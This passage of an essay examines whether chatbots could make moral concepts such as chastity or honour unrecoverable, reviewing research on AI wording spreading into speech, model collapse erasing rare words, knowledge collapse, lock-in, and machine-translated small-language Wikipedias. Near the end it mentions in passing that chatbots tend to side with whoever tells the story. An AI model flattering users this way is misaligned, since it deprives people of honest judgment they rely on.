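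More usefully, Miletić and Falk measured whether the contexts in which people use a word had changed. For each word, a program finds the 100 words that people use most similarly and calculates how similar their use is. If the similarity has increased over time, people are probably using the word in a narrower range of contexts. Applied to "friend" or "loyal", this method might detect a concept becoming shallower even if people use the word as often as before.

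It still wouldn't show whether people understand a concept or live by it. To find out, researchers could present unfamiliar cases of chastity or friendship to people who get most of their advice from a chatbot and to people who get it from friends or a congregation. They could ask both groups for their reasons, then return to the same people a few years later.

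## Could AI make values unrecoverable, or keep them within reach?

Suppose such a study found that people who relied on chatbots had a poorer grasp of chastity than people who relied on a congregation. The congregation could still teach the chatbot users. AI would do more lasting harm if it helped cause everyone to stop living by the concept, leaving learners with only the records.

### From a chatbot's habits to a lost concept

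Nobody has shown that AI has caused a community to lose a moral concept. The fear that this could happen depends on roughly the following chain of causes.

1. Chatbots favour common values more heavily than people do.
2. People who use chatbots pick up their wording.
3. AI-written text becomes part of what everybody reads, and part of what companies use to train later models.
4. Learners meet the rarer moral concepts less often.
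5. People take to a chatbot the quarrels and doubts they once took to an elder, a priest or a mediator.
6. The last people who live by the concept die without having taught it to anyone.

Comparisons of models' reasons with people's support the first step in the chain, at least for the models tested. The best evidence that people pick up a chatbot's wording comes from speech, where they can't paste in its text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tracked words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", through hundreds of thousands of unscripted podcast episodes. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than otherwise expected. In an experiment for the same paper, 496 people played a picture-guessing game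 with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23%.

But "delve" later fell below its expected level, around the time people learned to recognise it as a sign of AI. Somebody who says "mug" also still knows the word "cup". The chain requires people to stop using a moral word and eventually to stop understanding it, whereas these studies mostly track words that people have begun to use more. In writing, the pattern also differs between languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that words typical of AI had become more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

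AI-written text has become part of what people read. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, and that this share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. A page counts even if AI only edited it, so AI's share of the words must be smaller.

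Nobody seems to have measured whether children meet rare moral concepts less often as a result. Measuring this would require a record of what they hear at home as well as what they read.

There is more evidence that people ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a priest or a friend. *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (Evangelicals Now, 2026) takes its figure from OpenAI and adds that 45% of these questions concerned Islam and 34% Christianity. In a British poll reported in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. The research firm Barna found that one in three American adults consider AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's. However, *A surprising number of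 Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (DeRose, 2026) describes these users as a small but devoted group. These figures don't measure how many people stopped going to a priest. Someone who asks ChatGPT when Lent begins might otherwise have used a search engine, and may still go to confession.

The last step can happen without AI, as the history of dying languages shows. There is fairly good evidence that AI's wording and text are spreading, but little evidence about what children learn and whom adults consult, the two steps that matter most.

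### What copying does to rare words

Companies train new models partly on text from the web, which now includes the output of older models. Training on that output removes rare words first. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a series of very simple language models. The first learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later model learned only from text the previous one had produced. After twelve rounds, the text contained a fifth as many of the book's less common words as the first sample.

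Chance explains nearly all of this. A word that occurs once in a sample may not occur in the next one, and a model can't learn a word that is missing from its training text. Le could predict the losses almost exactly from word frequencies alone. Adding fresh human text slowed the losses and then stopped them. With 10% fresh text in each round, about half of the less common words survived, and with 50%, 86% did. Keeping all the earlier training text saved all of them. Selecting the output that was most probable by the standard of human writing left only about 2%. A company that filters its training data for text that sounds normal could therefore do more damage to "chaste" than one that doesn't filter.

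Companies keep their old novels and sermons as training data, so training on other models' output is unlikely by itself to remove "chaste" from a chatbot's vocabulary. Le tested ten rounds of such training on a small model, OPT-125m, restarting each round from weights trained on human text, and the model still had 59% of its rarer words at the end. The greater danger is that models will keep the word but seldom use it.

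Having several different models may also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same training text among one, two, four or sixteen models and repeatedly retrained them on their pooled output. A single model predicted real Wikipedia text best in the first few rounds, but it deteriorated quickly, and over ten rounds a group of four did best. Hodel and West did not study values, and their models (OPT-125m and GPT-2) were tiny by current standards. Still, their result gives some reason to hope that a Yoruba model and a Catholic one would preserve things that a single global model would lose.

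### Would people notice in time?

People can look for what a chatbot leaves out, which is the main difference between them and models that learn from other models. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulated 25 people who could pay full price for a sample of everything there was to know, or less for an AI's sample, which left out anything far from the average. Public knowledge, made up of everyone's latest samples, ended up 0.09 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1 when AI was no cheaper, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half price.

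Two assumptions made a large difference. In the main version, each new generation treated existing public knowledge as all that could be known, and searched only within it. Without this assumption, unusual ideas still became scarcer, but the problem did not get worse over time. People could also offset much of the damage if they quickly noticed that neglected ideas had become valuable.

This second safeguard probably works better for remedies than for values. If doctors forget a rare treatment, patients die, and somebody may go back to the old journals. But if a society forgets chastity, there is no sign of the loss that everybody would interpret the same way. A believer would blame the loss for loneliness or broken families, while others might blame high rents.

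Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, point out that people who work out a problem for themselves often teach others something in the process, but have no reason to count that benefit when deciding how much effort to make. If AI solves the problem for them, they make less effort, and the community's general knowledge shrinks. In their theory, it can shrink to nothing even while each person still gets good advice.

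A family quarrel shows how this might apply to values. A woman asks her aunt whether she must forgive her brother. The aunt has to think about it, the cousins overhear her reasons, and one of them remembers the answer ten years later. If the woman asks a chatbot instead, she may get equally good advice, but the cousins learn nothing from it and the aunt gets less practice at giving advice.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that collapse happens in this theory only if people cut their own effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. AI's advice must also be accurate enough to tempt them. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the theory treats each generation as a set of identical people and has no overlap between generations, so it leaves out grandmothers. This omission is serious for moral concepts, because a grandmother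 may go on correcting her grandchildren long after her own children have stopped asking her anything.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Even people who keep looking for other views may end up agreeing with one another if they all consult the same AI. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define "lock-in" as a state in which one set of ideas or values becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade or vanish. They think chatbots could cause this by learning people's opinions and repeating them back, because people take the repetition for independent support.

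They first show this mathematically. Many people are trying to estimate some quantity, and each combines her own observations with what an AI reports. The AI's report already combines everybody's opinions, so she unknowingly counts her own twice. The AI then learns her more confident opinion and passes it on. The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: how many users there are, the weight the AI gives each user, and the weight each user gives the AI. Everybody eventually arrives at the truth if the product is at most 1, but they are certain to settle on something false if it is more than 1. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are slightly more than a tenth.

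The users in this model never talk to each other or learn to discount the AI. And when people decide how much loyalty to give a brother, nothing obviously corresponds to a true quantity. The part of the argument that applies to values is that people could become more alike and more confident without finding any new reason.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 artificial people and an "authority", all run on GPT-4.1-Nano. Each person held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether a falling population would be good for the young. In every round they consulted the authority, which had summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions that had been widely spread were clustered near one end of the scale after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the artificial people to consult the authority and gave them no new evidence from elsewhere,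 so the result may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano follows instructions more than how people change their minds.

Their last test used about 838,000 real conversations between some 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages were. Over the year, these concepts became less varied in conversations with GPT-4 but more varied in those with GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of the effect of new versions pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

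Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety dropped when new versions arrived. Perhaps a new version was better at some task, so people brought it more of the same work. Messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to what people value, since someone who no longer asks GPT-4 about God may have started asking a rabbi.

### A toy model of a disappearing word

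An invented example shows how a moderate fall in the use of a word could lead to its disappearance. All the numbers in it are made up. Suppose a child learns the word "chaste" if she meets it at least five times while growing up. If a share *x* of adults know the word, she meets it 10*x* times on average, so ten times if everybody knows it. The actual number varies by chance, following the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events. If the average is *m*, her chance of meeting the word at least five times is

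1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6 + *m*⁴/24).

This is also the share of her generation who will know the word as adults. If everybody knows it at first, *m* is 10 and the formula gives 97%. Repeating the calculation for later generations brings the share to 96%, where it stays.

Now suppose AI writes half the text children read, and uses the word a fifth as often as people do. The human half supplies 5*x* encounters and the AI half *x*, so the average falls from 10*x* to 6*x*. The table starts from the settled level of 96%.

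| Generation | AI stays | AI stops after one generation | AI stops after two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 39% | 81% | 39% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 95% | 28% |
| 5 | 0% | 96% | 16% |

(If everybody knew the word at the start, the first column would run 100%, 71%, 43%, 12% and 0.1%.)

Without AI, the word recovers if more than about 43% of adults know it and dies out if fewer do. After one generation of AI writing, the share who know it is still well above this level. After two, it is just below, so the word keeps disappearing even when AI stops writing. After three, only 9% know the word, and even if AI stopped writing then, only 0.2% of the next generation would know it.

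The outcome also depends heavily on how much of the text AI writes. If it wrote 20%, the share of adults who know the word would settle at about 80%. If it wrote 24%, more than half of adults would still know the word after ten generations, but hardly anyone would by the fourteenth. Children learn most of their moral words from conversation rather than from web pages, so the similarity to the web figure is no reason for alarm.

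Other assumptions matter just as much. If meeting the word once were enough to learn it, 99.7% of people would know it even with AI writing half the text. The example also assumes that AI text replaces human text. If children read as much human writing as before and added an equal amount of AI writing, they would meet the word 12*x* times on average, and AI would help preserve it. A child can also ask a chatbot what "chaste" means and get five examples in a minute, and one scolding from a grandmother probably teaches more than five passing mentions in novels.

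The example also models society as a single group. A congregation whose members use the word among themselves could keep it after everyone else had lost it. By the same arithmetic, though, at least 84% of the language its children encounter would have to come from other members, which would be difficult for a family with a television.

Deliberate teaching could bring back a forgotten word. Suppose schools set old books in which each child meets the word an average of five times, however few adults know it. Even if nobody knew the word at the start, 56% of the next generation would learn it and 92% of the one after, with AI still writing half of everything else. But such teaching alone could restore, at most, people's understanding of the word.

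### AI as an archive

AI can help recover old books. In 2025 contestants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a prize competition, used machine learning and X-ray scans to find the title of a scroll burned in the eruption of Vesuvius in the year 79. Unrolling the scroll would have destroyed it. It was *On Vices*, by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. If the rest becomes readable, scholars will have a new record of what some people in the ancient world considered vices, and they will probably understand much of it because they can read Greek.

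Most archives have the simpler problem that nobody consults them. Peterson argues that if everybody thinks some information is not worth looking up, it is "neglected and useless", although it still exists. A language model can search thousands of sermons and court records for arguments about chastity, which would take a historian years. In Peterson's simulation, cheap AI draws people away from unusual ideas because its output leaves those ideas out. AI could have the opposite effect if people used it to find unusual ideas.

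*Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, an essay by a researcher at Cornell University, points out that English and Western institutions dominated the early internet, and that entire bodies of knowledge and experience remain undigitised. Someone who asks a chatbot about the values of a people with few digitised records will still get a fluent answer, and may have no way of telling how little information it is based on.

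### Talking to the past

Some researchers hope that AI can also show how things looked to people now dead. The easy way is to ask an ordinary chatbot to answer as, say, an English clergyman of 1820, but its training data includes much that was written later. In 2025 the literary scholar Ted Underwood and two colleagues, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens, tested whether a modern model could write like people of an earlier period. Showing it examples of period prose was not enough. Further training on such prose produced imitations that a computer program could not distinguish from the real thing, though human readers still could. The three tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require a model trained on period texts from the start.

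Such models now exist. In December 2025 a group that included the Zurich economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on text from before set cutoff dates, the earliest being 1913. The 1913 version's training text contains no account of the First World War. A student could describe a new case to it, such as an officer who refuses a challenge because his wife is ill, and ask what people would think of him. She could then check its answers against letters and newspapers from the period that were not in its training data, much as a reader of the *Iliad* can test her grasp of *aidos* on the *Odyssey*.

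If the answers proved reliable, the student could question a source about cases nobody wrote down, which no historian of honour has been able to do before. That might take her well into the grade of understanding. But the model's answers would be informed guesses about what people who published would have said. Women, servants and the poor published much less, so she would learn more about the officer's honour than about his cook's.

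The method also needs enormous amounts of text. Ranke-4B learned from about 80 billion tokens (words and parts of words). All the surviving Greek literature from Homer to the fall of Byzantium is several hundred times smaller, and the Crow of Plenty Coups's generation left a few books, mostly through translators. So historical models will probably work best for outlooks like the Edwardian gentleman's, which people can already understand fairly well. There is usually too little text to train a model on the values in most danger of becoming unrecoverable at that grade.

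### Small languages, good tools and bad articles

AI's most useful work for people reviving a language may be routine tasks such as transcription. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has trained speech-recognition software on recordings from its own community, and can use it to transcribe radio archives of elders who grew up speaking Māori. The recordings contain the elders' reasons and reproaches, and transcripts make these much easier for a learner to find. The community keeps control of the software and the data.

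Models can also learn some of a language from very little material. Researchers gave one of Google's Gemini models a grammar of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and it learned to translate some sentences. Seth Aycock and colleagues reported in 2025 that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples rather than its explanations of the grammar. If the same is true of moral words, that is another reason to record conversations rather than definitions.

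Outsiders have used such tools to write articles for some small-language editions of Wikipedia, without speakers to check the results. The journalist Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, had found almost no articles by people who spoke the language. Many contributors had pasted in machine translations. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr asked for the site to close, and the Wikimedia committee responsible agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

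Developers often rely on Wikipedia when they train models in small languages, because little other text is online. Bad translations there can make the next model translate badly, so the loop between AI output and training data is a practical risk for these languages. Greenlandic has tens of thousands of speakers who can recognize a nonsense article, but people reviving a language that nobody speaks could not. A false entry for a word meaning "shame" or "duty" might then become the word's meaning. In such a case AI would damage the record, on which all the other grades depend.

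### Could a chatbot correct its users?

However good records are, they can't correct a learner's mistakes. The mother who wants to know whether she can use an old word to praise a child for eating her peas still needs somebody to tell her when she has got it wrong. A chatbot will do that patiently at any hour, so perhaps it could replace the community that has gone.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a language to a codebook that a community maintains. A word is only an entry number, and what it stands for is in the heads of the people who use it. Text contains the entry numbers and the relations among them, so a model can learn from it which words belong together but has to infer what they stand for. The paper compares the model to a person born blind, who learns from conversation what animals look like and gets most of it right, but is less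 accurate about colours than about other features.

On this view, a model's lack of experience is less of an obstacle than one might expect. A blind man can correct a sighted child who thinks that giraffes have short necks. A model trained on Greek could likewise correct a student who called a boastful speech an expression of *aidos*, whether or not the model is conscious. It could be a good teacher for students practicing on cases that the texts more or less settle.

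It is much less suitable for questions the texts don't settle. If the mother asks about the peas, the model will extend the old usage somehow, and she can't check whether old speakers would have extended it the same way. A living community would settle the question through use. If every family reviving the language asked the same chatbot, its guess would become the rule, and the company behind it could change the rule with its next update.

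Chatbots also tend to side with whoever is telling the story, as they did with the Reddit quarrels. An elder is useful partly because she may tell you that you behaved shamefully, and because you will have to keep seeing her afterwards. A user who dislikes a chatbot's verdict can rephrase the question or close the window.

The difficulty is greater still for honour, because other people have to grant it. A model could tell a man exactly what the officers of 1829 would have thought of him, but it could not readmit him to their company. With the model's help, he might make engaged use of the concept, somewhat as Don Quixote did with his romances, and with better information about the rules. But a real option requires other people who will treat him differently according to what he does, and talking to a chatbot does not supply them.

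Communities also have opinions about who may correct them. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) describes how a Catholic website launched an AI "priest" and removed its clerical title within two days, after a public backlash. The software gave the same sort of answers after the change. Catholics had objected to putting a machine in the role of someone whose answers they were supposed to heed.

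A community that still exists could give a model a smaller role. A congregation might train one on its own sermons and rulings, let teenagers ask it the questions they are too embarrassed to ask an elder, and have the elders read a sample of the answers and overrule the bad ones. The congregation would still need elders whom the teenagers meet in person. Some theoretical work supports keeping such systems local. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a model of learning, systems trained on nearby or specialised data always helped people learn, while replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect.

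The elders' corrections would also be worth keeping. Most of the data companies train models on shows people using words as they see fit. Much less of it shows one person telling another, "No, that isn't what we mean by chaste," and then explaining why. People who live by a concept correct children and newcomers this way all the time, but usually no one writes it down. A small community could record a few hundred such exchanges in a year, but only while someone there still knows the concept well enough to correct others.
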